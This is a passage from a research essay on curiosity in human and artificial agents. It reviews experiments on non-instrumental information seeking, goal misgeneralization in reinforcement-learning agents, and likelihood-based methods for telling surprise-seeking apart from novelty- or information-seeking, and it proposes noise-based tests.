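Psychologists have faced the same problem with people, and they usually solve it by offering advance news of an outcome that the person can't influence. In *Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with an amount of money attached to each colour. A computer drew one marble, and the participant won or lost that amount whether or not they saw the result. In one of the experiments, seeing it meant waiting another three to six seconds. The 34 people in the final sample chose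 to wait on 45.4% of trials.

Participants were more willing to wait for a result when it was more uncertain, for losses as well as gains. They also preferred hearing about gains. The two effects were largely independent, which suggests that people want to reduce uncertainty and, separately, prefer good news.

Another experiment set these motives against each other. In it, 257 people were shown two lotteries and received the prizes from both, but could choose only one prize to see in advance. Seeing the prize from the lottery with the wider range would remove more uncertainty about the total, while seeing the prize from the lottery with the higher average would more often bring good news. Uncertainty alone guided 43 people in the expected direction, and 45 were guided only by a preference for the higher average. Another 127 showed both tendencies, and 14 showed no reliable sensitivity to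 either. In a companion task where people had to give up winnings for advance news, they paid very little.

People will also accept pain to learn a result they can't change. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could immediately learn the predetermined result of a coin-flip lottery in exchange for pain. They accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials. They wanted to know the result more when the average prize was larger and when the two possible prizes were further apart.

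One objection is that such people may simply enjoy looking forward to a prize once they know it is coming, which would explain why they prefer news about gains. Rats show a similar bias. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* describes an experiment in which they strongly preferred an informative option that couldn't bring them more reward, but pursued signals of coming reward more readily than equally informative signals of no reward.

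Savouring can't easily explain why uncertainty also makes people curious about losses. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools, 2021) found that people reported being more curious but less happy when they were more uncertain. People may therefore seek news partly to end an unpleasant state. Both savouring and relief from uncertainty are belief-directed in the sense used here, because they depend on what the person expects and not only on what they receive. The objection is serious for the claim that people want knowledge for its own sake, but less so for the claim that they want something about their own beliefs.

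A different objection is that the news was useful after all. Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, adapted a model by Pierson and Goodman in which early news helps people plan. You can't change whether you got a job, but you can start preparing for it. Let $p$ be the probability of the event, $U$ the benefit of having planned for it, $C$ the effort of planning, and $k$ the price of the news. Someone who buys the news plans only if the event is going to happen, and can expect

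$$p\,(U - C) - k$$

Without the news, the person can plan anyway, which is worth $pU - C$, or relax, which is worth $L$. With $U = 1.5$, $C = 0.8$, $k = 0.1$ and $L = 0.25$, the news is worth getting only if $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.875, and it is worth most when $p = 0.7$. Someone who wanted only to reduce uncertainty would value it most when $p = 0.5$.

Bari and Gershman asked 227 people to imagine that they might win or lose $1,000 in an hour, with a probability between 1% and 99%. They could pay nothing, $5 or $100 to find out immediately. On average, people were more eager to know when the event was more likely, which fits planning better than a simple wish to reduce uncertainty. The choices were hypothetical, and people might behave differently with their own money.

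*Why do we seek information about the future?* (Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov, 2026) proposes that people and animals value useless information because information is usually useful in nature. If so, a preference for information could develop because information helps them get other things, and still operate when it doesn't. The same could be true of an artificial agent trained where looking around usually helped.

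### Controls for usefulness

These experiments suggest how to test an artificial agent, although nobody has yet combined the steps into one procedure for noise. The pictures must be useless by construction, so the experimenter can draw them in advance from a random source unconnected to the tiger, the rewards or anything the agent will do later. Each picture is then equally likely under every state of the task, and the agent can't infer anything about the state from it. Unlike lottery news, the pictures also give no opportunity for savouring, since none of them is a sign of a coming reward.

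The agent then has to learn that the pictures are useless, and telling it may not be enough. Van Lieshout and colleagues removed five of their 146 participants for believing they could influence the lottery, even though the instructions said they couldn't. An artificial agent should play many rounds in which it sees what is behind the door it opens. Once its choice of door no longer depends on the pictures, the experimenter can start counting the agent's looks at the television.

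*Changing the stakes* is another test. With a fixed number of rounds, raising the tiger's penalty from 100 to 1,000 raises the best lead from three to four and the average number of sounds from 4.2 to 5.7. If the experimenter puts the same reward behind both doors, the sounds become useless, so an agent that cares only about the reward opens a door at once. An agent that mistakes the pictures for clues should respond to the stakes in the same way, but one that watches for the sake of surprise should keep watching even when both doors are safe.

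The stakes must not change how much the agent gives up to watch the television. If each look delays the next round, the agent gives up more by watching when the prizes are larger, so even an agent that seeks surprise may watch less. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds, allowing up to ten looks in each, and keeping the penalty per look constant. The looks should also come before the agent chooses a door, so that an agent that mistakes them for clues has a chance to use them.

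If the agent keeps giving up points to see the pictures under these conditions, their usefulness for the task no longer explains its behaviour. The agent could still be looking because it prefers changing pictures, so the learned loop has to be available for the same number of points. It could also be looking out of a habit from training. If the agent can still learn, a habit should weaken over many rounds in which looking loses points and brings no benefit. An agent that seeks surprise has a reason to keep looking, because every look surprises it.

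## The reward used in training and the goal the trained agent has

Training an agent with a reward for surprise doesn't guarantee that it learns to seek surprise. Pathak and colleagues' curious agent has two parts, a module that computes the reward and a policy that chooses actions. The reward affects the policy only by changing its weights during training, so deleting the reward module afterwards wouldn't change how the policy acts.

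If the only noise source in training were a bright screen on the north wall, a policy that learned to go to that screen would earn as much reward as one that learned to look for anything it couldn't predict. Both would fixate on the screen, but the first wouldn't have a belief-directed goal.

Pathak and colleagues trained a policy on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then tested it on the next two levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 711 on the first level, 319 on the third, which also takes place in daylight, and only 32 on the second, which takes place at night. The policy had apparently learned what to do when the game looked a certain way. This doesn't settle what its goal was, because a surprise-seeking agent that couldn't make sense of the dark images would also have failed.

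When the researchers resumed curiosity training on the third level, the distance fell from 319 to 97.5. They explain that the agent couldn't get past a difficult point, so once it had learned the part before that point, it earned almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated. The frozen policy had kept moving through the level even though the reward could no longer sustain that behavior.

### The coin at the end of the level

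The best-known case of agents learning a substitute for their reward is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

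The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" fits its behavior better.

Some agents reach the coin by accident, so a baseline is necessary. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

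More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose total reward is scaled from 0 to 1 and the noise is somewhere other than the north wall in 1% of training rooms. A policy that always goes to the north wall loses at most 0.01 on average, and imperfect training may never correct it. They propose concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In their grid worlds,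 this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, but it didn't always work.

It is also hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that 108 maze agents tended to favour shape over colour. Their preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of new pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Goals from early training also persisted after the agents were trained to pursue something else.

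An agent can also learn to value something that was only useful as a means. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where keys were scarce and rewarded them for opening chests, each of which required a key. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, including those they had no use for. An agent trained on tasks where looking around helps might come to value looking around for its own sake. So an agent trained without a curiosity reward may still have a goal that concerns its own beliefs.

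### Moving the noise

These experiments suggest a way to test a curious agent. Suppose the agent trained in a room with a noisy screen on the north wall and a panel of eight lamps that showed a repeating loop. It learned the loop, so the lamps no longer gave it reward, and it now stays at the screen. The experimenter freezes the agent's weights and makes three changes, each in a separate session. If the weights kept updating, the surprise reward could train the agent during the test to seek the noise in its new place, whatever it had learned before.

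| What the policy learned to seek | The noisy screen moves to the south wall | The screen shows the loop and the lamps show noise | The screen and lamps show the loop and a speaker plays random notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north wall | Stays at the north wall | Stays at the screen | Stays at the screen |
| The bright screen | Follows the screen | Stays at the screen | Stays at the screen |
| Pictures in an irregular order | Follows the screen | Goes to the lamps | Leaves the screen and ignores the speaker |
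| Anything it can't predict | Follows the screen | Goes to the lamps | Goes to the speaker |

These predictions come from reasoning, and nobody appears to have run this combination of tests. If the agent knows the loop and still stays at the screen when it shows the loop, that is strong evidence against a goal of seeking surprise. Going to the speaker is the best evidence for that goal, because the noise differs from training in both place and appearance.

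Ignoring the speaker is harder to interpret, since the agent may never have learned to use sound. Before freezing the weights, the experimenter should train the agent on a task that requires it to find a sound. A second speaker playing a familiar tune would then show whether the agent goes to any sound.

The experimenter also has to state whether the frozen policy draws each action at random according to its probabilities or always takes the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two rules using the same trained weights. On new CoinRun levels, agents scored 5.72 with random draws and 3.57 with the most probable action, while purely random play scored 3.28. In the game Miner, the respective scores were 5.93, 0.60 and 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top action may repeat the same failing moves, but did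 not isolate the cause. Such an agent could get stuck in front of a screen without being attracted to it, so the test should use both rules and include a random agent for comparison.

### What a frozen network can believe

It is less clear what an agent's "belief" is when its weights are frozen. The forward model that computed the reward may still make good predictions, but a policy that receives nothing from it can't act on them. The policy's weights may contain fixed expectations, such as the order of the loop. Only the agent's memory, or its context (the input a sequence model has received so far), can change during a run.

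A policy that sees one picture at a time and has no memory can't distinguish the loop from noise made of the same pictures, so its fixation can't depend on whether their order is predictable. Pathak and colleagues' policy had a memory and also received the four latest frames. If each frame showed a new picture, four would usually be enough to recognize the 42-step loop, because four frames of noise would match the loop's order only one time in 36.

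Changes in context can act much like changes in belief. Elmoznino and colleagues treat a frozen sequence model as averaging the forecasts of all possible environments, weighted by how probable the history makes each one:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{history})\; P(\text{next} \mid \text{last state and action},\, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment. If these can vary continuously, like a coin's bias, the sum becomes an integral. The history changes how much each possible $\theta$ counts in the sum, but it doesn't change the network's weights. An ideal network trained on many coins, with every bias equally likely, would make the same forecasts as the Bayesian agent at the coin.

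Elmoznino and colleagues also trained policies to seek observations that such a model found surprising. In one environment, the policy chose points on a map to measure, and the measurements were noisy on alternate tiles of a checkerboard. The noisy tiles were the same in every episode, so the policy could have learned where they were. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the unreliable colour varied between games, and the policy wasn't told which it was. In both environments, the surprise-seeking policy collected less useful data than one that acted at random.

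The Mastermind result suggests that a policy can find a new noise source using only its history. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers scored how useful the data was but did not report how often the policy chose the unreliable colour.

To test whether memory matters, an experimenter could repeatedly play a recording of the same irregular sequence to a frozen agent with enough memory to learn it. An agent whose goal depends on its own forecasts should lose interest after a few repetitions, while one that merely likes irregular sequences should keep watching.

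An experimenter could get further evidence by training a probe, a small model that reads some quantity from the network's internal activity, in this case its forecast of the next picture. If the probe reads accurate forecasts for the loop and even odds for the noise, but the agent treats the two alike, the agent's goal probably doesn't depend on predictability. If the probe shows no difference, the agent may not have learned the loop, and treating the two alike is weak evidence about its goal.

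A probe may also find information that the policy never uses. The CoinRun agents had a second component, the critic, which estimated future reward to guide the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, yet the agent, controlled by the policy, ran through the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of its behavior. A stronger test would alter the internal forecast so that the network treated the noise as familiar, then check whether the agent left.

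### Curiosity in language-model agents

A language model is a network that learns to predict text, and a language-model agent uses one to take actions, such as calling tools and reading the results. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. The model's basic training penalizes poor predictions, but this doesn't mean the agent will avoid surprising text, just as rewarding an agent for surprise in training doesn't mean it will seek surprise afterward.

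Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. Raising the randomness of a model's output, or searching through many possible answers, produces more variety without improving the model's predictions about its environment. From earlier research they draw four ingredients of curiosity:

- a component that can learn to predict the environment
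- updates to that component from current experience
- an intrinsic reward for improvement
- actions chosen in relation to that reward.

A fifth ingredient, choosing what to predict, applies when the environment doesn't supply a target.

The main objection is that a model's predictions improve as its context grows. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may provide the prediction and the updating. They reply that the agent doesn't choose actions for what they would teach it, and that it loses the improvement when the context is gone. The first reply matters more for a noise test than the second, because an agent could fixate on noise within a single context. Their definition is also narrower than that of a belief-directed goal, which includes wanting surprise even when predictions don't improve.

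For some systems, their conclusion is stronger than their own standard allows. They say that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, one should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. For such cases they propose behavioral tests, such as checking whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. To rule out a preference for surprise, one of the actions would have to produce noise.

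Methods called curiosity may reward something else. *CDE* (2025) gives a language model a bonus for responses to which the model itself assigns low probability. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, because the model could otherwise earn it with improbable but poor answers. Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus measures the model's uncertainty about its own output, not about the world. The bonus also lets the model be its own source of noise.

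Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, come closer to rewarding a belief about the world. Their agent searches for documents to answer questions. They estimate its belief state by sampling 12 answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and comparing their probabilities with and without the retrieved text. Their theory rewards information gain, but the reward they use in training is different:

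$$r_t = \ln p(c^* \mid \text{with evidence}) - \ln p(c^* \mid \text{without evidence})$$

Here $c^*$ is the group containing the correct answer. Suppose the agent thinks two answers equally likely, and a misleading document makes it 90% sure of the wrong one. Entropy falls by 0.37 nats, which counts as information gain, but the reward is $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. The agent also earns a reward for a correct final answer.

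Adding the information reward to a small model's training raised its average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 29.9% to 34.6%. A random string should earn nothing under this reward unless it changes the probability of the correct answer. But the main experiments don't include a source of random text, and the trained agent may have learned a simpler habit, such as searching until it finds a name.

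Language-model agents may also ignore useful information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes tests in which researchers left a file containing the solution in the agent's working environment. The model gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in only 37% of attempts, and in 53% when a prompt told it to reflect on its discovery. Changing the randomness of its output made almost no difference. If such an agent ignored noise, that would be weak evidence about whether it seeks surprise.

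### A proposed test with paid tools

No published experiment on how language-model agents treat irreducible noise has come to light, though one may exist. The following test is a proposal.

The agent does a simple task for points and can call three tools, losing one point per call. The first returns random strings, the second returns strings in a repeating order that the agent can learn, and the third always returns the same string. No reply helps with the task. The random and learnable tools use the same seven short strings, arranged like the noise and the new sequence in the four-screen design. The strings are short because long random ones resemble passwords, which an agent might collect in case they are useful.

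*The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a partial precedent, a method that lets a language model choose among information sources by weighing expected information gain against price. In the proposed test, no such formula would guide the agent's choice.

The tools should have neutral names that are swapped between runs. The instructions should say that the replies are useless and that the agent need not call any tool, since it might otherwise take the tools' presence as a request to use them. The experimenter can check whether the agent has learned the repeating order by copying the conversation at any point and asking the agent, in the copy, to predict the next reply.

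| What the agent pays for | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Random and learnable strings at first, then only random ones | It seeks surprise, or it is still looking for a pattern |
| Random and learnable strings at first, then nothing | It seeks information |
| Random and learnable strings throughout | It likes varied input |
| All three tools throughout | It calls tools out of habit or thinks it should |
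| Nothing | It has no interest in the replies, or it rarely explores |

The experimenter can distinguish surprise-seeking from a search for a pattern by telling some copies of the agent exactly how each tool works, including the full order of the learnable strings. A copy that believes this has nothing left to learn from the tools. An information-seeking agent should then stop buying strings, while a surprise-seeking one should keep buying random ones.

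## Fitting rival goals to recorded behaviour

An agent that seeks surprise won't buy a random string at every opportunity, and an agent with no interest in the strings will sometimes buy one by accident. Real records therefore rarely match a prediction such as "watches throughout" exactly. An experimenter can still compare the goals by calculating how probable the agent's choices would be under each one.

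### From a goal to a probability

The experimenter starts by working out how much each action is worth to an agent with a given goal. This action value, $Q(b,a)$, depends on the agent's belief state $b$ and the action $a$. It includes the immediate reward and everything the agent can expect afterwards:

$$Q(b,a) = r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(b', a')$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $o$ is a possible next observation, $b'$ is the agent's belief after seeing it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

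If the experimenter assumed that agents always take the most valuable action, a single slip would rule out the correct goal. The usual solution is a softmax, a formula that makes better actions more probable without making worse ones impossible:

$$P(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(b,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the agent's choices are. If one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other and $\tau$ is 0.5, it takes the better one 88% of the time.

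*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers reached this formula from different assumptions. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them, but their choices look random because an observer can't see every passing influence on their preferences. In the machine-learning version, the agent actually randomizes.

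The likelihood of a goal is the probability of the whole record if the agent has that goal, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. Because this product is usually tiny, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The goal with the higher likelihood fits the record better.

Most goals also have adjustable parameters, such as the temperature or the weight given to surprise relative to task reward. With enough parameters, a goal can fit both the pattern in the recorded behaviour and its chance details. The experimenter should therefore set the parameters using one part of the data and compare the goals on the rest.

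### What inverse reinforcement learning leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. In its standard form, the reward depends on the state of the world and the action, and the method assumes that the agent knows how the world works.

Suppose an experimenter fits a reward to the recorded behaviour of a surprise-seeking agent that stays at a television with eight random channels. The method can assign a reward of 3 bits per step to being at the television, which fits the record as well as the agent's true goal does. The mistake appears only if the agent learns the order of the channels and leaves, because the fitted reward still predicts that it will stay. A reward for particular observations fails in the same way.

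A reward can also depend on the agent's beliefs if the experimenter counts them as part of the state. This is difficult in practice because the experimenter can't observe the beliefs and has to infer them from what the agent saw and did.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed a method for inferring an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. They assume that the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs but may be wrong about how the world works. The method starts with a guess about the agent's rewards and assumptions about the world. It uses that guess to estimate what the agent believed at each moment, adjusts the guess to make the recorded choices more probable, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

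One test of the method used a simulated animal that looked for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and a colour on each box gave an unreliable clue to whether it held food. The animal lost 0.3 points for opening a box and 0.2 for each move between locations. It also had mistaken beliefs, such as that food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.2 per step, when the true figure was 0.15. From 5,000 steps of behaviour, the method approximately recovered the animal's rewards and assumptions, and its estimates of the animal's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones.

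The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated one did, which should have made it open the boxes more. But the fit also overestimated how much the animal disliked opening them. These errors largely cancelled, so the fitted and simulated animals chose each action about equally often and waited about as long between openings.

Wu and colleagues' method infers beliefs, but its rewards still depend on the state of the world. If an agent with such a reward is unsure of the state, it expects an average of the possible rewards, weighted by its beliefs. Suppose a television is worth 1 point when on and 0 when off. An agent that is 50% sure it is on expects 0.5 points, halfway between what it would expect if it were sure the television was on and if it were sure it was off. An agent that wants to be certain would value being sure either way equally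 and the 50% belief least. No combination of rewards for "on" and "off" produces that pattern.

To test for a belief-directed goal, the experimenter has to add a term for it:

$$r(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + w\,G(b,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for the state of the world, and $G(b,a)$ is a quantity such as expected surprise or expected information gain. The weight $w$ then determines whether the agent's goal concerns its own beliefs. If $w$ is zero, the goal concerns only the world. This extension follows from the mathematics, but Wu and colleagues did not test it.

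### Noise and the learned loop

Suppose an agent can either watch a screen or earn 0.9 points per step elsewhere. It can switch at any time, and its choice doesn't affect what is available later, so only the immediate rewards matter. Its temperature is about 0.41, as estimated from earlier choices between known numbers of points.

The screen shows noise made from seven pictures, with 1.79 nats of surprise per picture. The agent watches on 90 of the last 100 steps. A surprise-seeking agent that values each nat at 1 point would gain 0.89 points by watching, so the softmax predicts that it watches with a probability of 0.9. But an agent that likes flicker and values each change of picture at 1.8 points would gain 0.9 points by watching, and the prediction is again 0.9. The likelihood ratio is

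$$\frac{0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10}}{0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10}} = 1$$

The record can't separate the two goals, and watching for another thousand steps wouldn't help.

The experimenter now replaces the noise with a loop of the same pictures that the agent already knows, and the agent watches on 8 of 100 steps. Without changing any of the values, the surprise goal now predicts watching with a probability of 0.1, because the pictures are no longer surprising. The flicker goal still predicts 0.9. The likelihood ratio is

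$$\frac{0.1^{8} \times 0.9^{92}}{0.9^{8} \times 0.1^{92}} = 9^{84} \approx 10^{80}$$

in favour of surprise. The noise session determined the values and the loop session tested them, so this is also an example of comparing goals on held-out data.

The table adds two more candidates: an agent that seeks information but has nothing left to learn, and one that chooses at random. Log-likelihoods closer to zero indicate a better fit.

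| Goal | Predicted watching, noise | Predicted watching, loop | Log-likelihood, noise | Log-likelihood, loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.9 | 0.1 | −32.5 | −28.1 | −60.6 |
| Flicker | 0.9 | 0.9 | −32.5 | −212.7 | −245.2 |
| Information gain | 0.1 | 0.1 | −208.3 | −28.1 | −236.4 |
| None (random choice) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −69.3 | −69.3 | −138.6 |

Random choice fits the recorded behaviour better than either flicker or information gain, because both goals lead to confident predictions that are wrong. If surprise had not been on the list, only those two goals would have been compared with each other, which would have concealed how badly both fit. A random agent is therefore a useful baseline.

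The agent might also want both surprise and flicker. Fitting a weight for each gives about 1.06 points per nat of surprise and −0.10 points per change of picture. With 100 choices, the flicker weight has a standard error of about 0.15, so it is not good evidence that the agent cares about flicker.

The ratio of $10^{80}$ is far too large to take literally, because it treats 100 successive steps as 100 independent choices. An agent tends to stay where it is for a while, whether or not it is in front of a screen. If it decides only once every ten steps, the session contains about ten choices, and the ratio falls to roughly $9^{8.4}$, or 100 million. If a single decision settled the whole session, for example because the agent happened to turn left at the door, the ratio could be at most 9.

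The remedy is to run many separate sessions with the screens in different places, and to hold out whole sessions when testing the fit. Holding out scattered steps would be misleading because each step is nearly a copy of its neighbours. The experimenter can also give every candidate goal a parameter for repeating the previous choice, so that persistence isn't mistaken for a preference.

### People among fifty random pictures

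In the closest published comparison of this kind, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked human participants to find prizes by clicking through a network of images. Each image represented a state, and three disks below it were the available actions. Of the 61 states, three were prizes, six formed a path to them, two were traps that sent people back to the start, and 50 made up a random region.

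At the fourth state on the path, one disk led to a random image in the 50-image region. From there, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image. The region contained no prizes. The researchers made the first disk each person clicked at the fourth state lead to the region, so that everyone would see it.

Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had randomly assigned each person one prize, and the chance of reaching another was about one in 100 million. The researchers recruited 63 people and excluded two who didn't finish and four who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. Of the remaining 57 people, 21 found the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc prize and 17 the 4-franc prize.

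People who had found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for something better, while those who had found 4 francs, the best prize, had none. The less valuable the prize, the longer people searched in later rounds and the more of their time they spent in the random region. The 2-franc group searched about as long in the fifth round as in the second, although the statistical evidence for a constant search time is modest. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region.

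Not knowing the way back is an unlikely explanation for most of the visits. After the task, the researchers gave participants a sheet of images and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% drew each link on the route from the traps to the last state before the prize, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. The sheet also included one image from the random region and one that had never appeared. About 28% of participants connected the image from the random region to the right place on the path, and nobody connected the new one there. Half of those who drew the correct link had never made that move, so they had apparently understood how the region worked.

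### Four models of the same choices

To explain these choices, the researchers compared four models that differed only in their intrinsic reward. Each model used a softmax to combine the value of that reward with the value of money, and each could both plan with a learned map and form habits.

| Intrinsic reward | Formula | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | $-\ln \tilde p(s_t)$ | How rarely the person has seen this image |
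| Surprise | $-\ln p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | How unexpected the image is after the last click |
| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t-1} \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | How far the last click changed the person's forecast |
| None | 0 | Nothing; the model explores only because it starts out optimistic about finding money |

Here $\tilde p(s_t)$ is the share of past steps the person spent at that image, $p$ is the forecast of the next image, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between the old and new forecasts.

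Novelty and surprise both make the random region attractive, but not to the same degree. For someone who knows that all 50 images are equally likely, each random click brings $\ln 50 = 3.91$ nats of surprise, however often they have clicked before. Suppose a novelty-seeker has spent half their steps in the region, spread evenly. Each image then accounts for 1% of all steps and has a novelty of 4.61, compared with 2.77 for each of the eight path and trap states. If they spend 90% of their steps in the region, the novelty of each image falls to 4.02 and that of each other state rises to 4.38. Above about 86%, the path and trap states are more novel than the images. A novelty-seeker should therefore repeatedly leave the region and return to it.

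Modirshanechi and colleagues showed this difference by simulating agents with no interest in money, each driven by one of the intrinsic rewards, in the same network. Agents seeking information spent a smaller share of their time in the random region with each round, while those seeking novelty or surprise spent a larger share. By the fifth round, over half of the surprise-seeking agents could not leave the region within 3,000 actions.

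The researchers compared the models by fitting them to two-thirds of the participants and calculating the probability each model assigned to the choices of the remaining third. They rotated the groups so that everyone was tested once. Novelty was by far the most probable model for most participants, and information gain came second. Novelty also came first within each of the three prize groups.

The researchers used model recovery to check whether their procedure could identify the right model. They simulated 60 people from each fitted model, about as many as in the real data, and ran the whole comparison again on the simulated choices. The comparison identified the correct model every time. This check matters for any noise test because a comparison that can't identify a goal the experimenter chose has little value when the goal is unknown.

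The researchers also compared the overall behaviour of agents simulated from each model with that of people, using 43 statistics such as the time spent in the random region. The novelty model again came closest to human behaviour. Its most probable action matched the person's choice more than 40% of the time in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Is novelty a goal about uncertainty?

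Most of these people, then, behaved more as if they wanted to see images they had rarely seen than as if they wanted to be surprised or to learn. An observer who took their persistent visits to the noise as proof of a goal about uncertainty would have chosen a model that fitted their behaviour worse.

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, use a fridge to illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise. If you know that someone is collecting your fridge for repair, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising. In their experiment, 12 people searched a network of ten states and a goal, where each action always had the same result until the researchers swapped two states halfway through. People took 118 actions on average to reach the goal the first time, whereas clicking at random would have taken about 10,000. Seeking novelty explained their exploration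 better than seeking surprise or uncertainty did.

Xu and colleagues also point out that the frequency in their novelty formula can be read as the forecast of someone who treats every image as an independent draw and ignores what they have just clicked. Novelty is then surprise under a very crude model of the world, and seeking it would concern the agent's beliefs after all. The human data can't settle which description is right, but they do count against the idea that uncertainty about the next click drew people to the region.

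Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their three models with an intrinsic reward, which have 27 adjustable parameters each, as ways of summarizing thousands of choices, not as established accounts of how people think. They also note that participants were looking for money, so the result may not extend to people who explore without expecting a prize. Participants could act on the noise, as if changing channels, rather than just watch static. The researchers compare the task to scrolling through social media.

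### Evidence that people follow learning progress

Other experiments suggest that people do respond to what they can learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among several learning activities and found evidence that they track both how well they are doing and how fast they are improving. Choosing activities by both measures can keep people from wasting effort on what nobody could learn, while still encouraging them to try difficult activities that they could learn.

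In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 participants guessed where three cartoon characters hiding behind a long hedge would reappear. They earned nothing for correct guesses and could switch characters at any time. One character's position varied widely around a fairly stable spot, another's varied little around a spot that changed often, and the third was in between.

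Poli and colleagues modelled how each person learned and measured learning progress as the fall in prediction error from one trial to the next. People were more likely to leave a character when they were making less progress with it. The effect of novelty on leaving was weaker and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude from the experiment as a whole that both learning progress and novelty guide exploration, and that people tend to avoid extreme uncertainty.

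These results don't necessarily contradict the experiment with the random region. Participants there were searching for money among pictures, and a rarely seen picture could plausibly have led to a better prize. Behind the hedge, people always saw the same three characters, so they mainly stood to gain better predictions. The same person might follow novelty in one setting and learning progress in the other, in which case fitting their behaviour in either setting would not reveal a general goal.

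Learning progress also has no agreed formula. *The Curious U* (2025) notes that several different calculations could count as progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for measuring the size of the change in error regardless of its direction, and call for new experiments to distinguish between the rival versions.

The formula used for "learning progress" matters at a noise source. An agent that seeks a fall in error has no lasting reason to stay there, but one rewarded for the size of every change in error, up or down, does, because the errors keep varying at random. Averaging the errors over many trials before comparing them would remove most of this effect. A report that "learning progress" fits or doesn't fit a record therefore means little unless it gives the formula.

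### Scoring recordings after the fact

Fitting a model to every choice takes a lot of computing. A shortcut is to calculate how much surprise, novelty or information an agent collected, and assume that it wanted whatever it collected most of. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) provides data for judging this shortcut, although its purpose was to compare possible objectives without training a new agent for each one.

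They recorded 2.1 billion steps from agents in three Atari games and Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. Some agents had trained on the game's score, some on curiosity rewards, and some on both. Others moved at random or did nothing. The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that they could count how often each image and each transition occurred. They then scored every agent's whole history on three intrinsic objectives:

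- input entropy, which is the average novelty of the images the agent saw
- information gain, which is how much the agent could have learned about which images follow which
- empowerment, here the agent's control over what it saw next.

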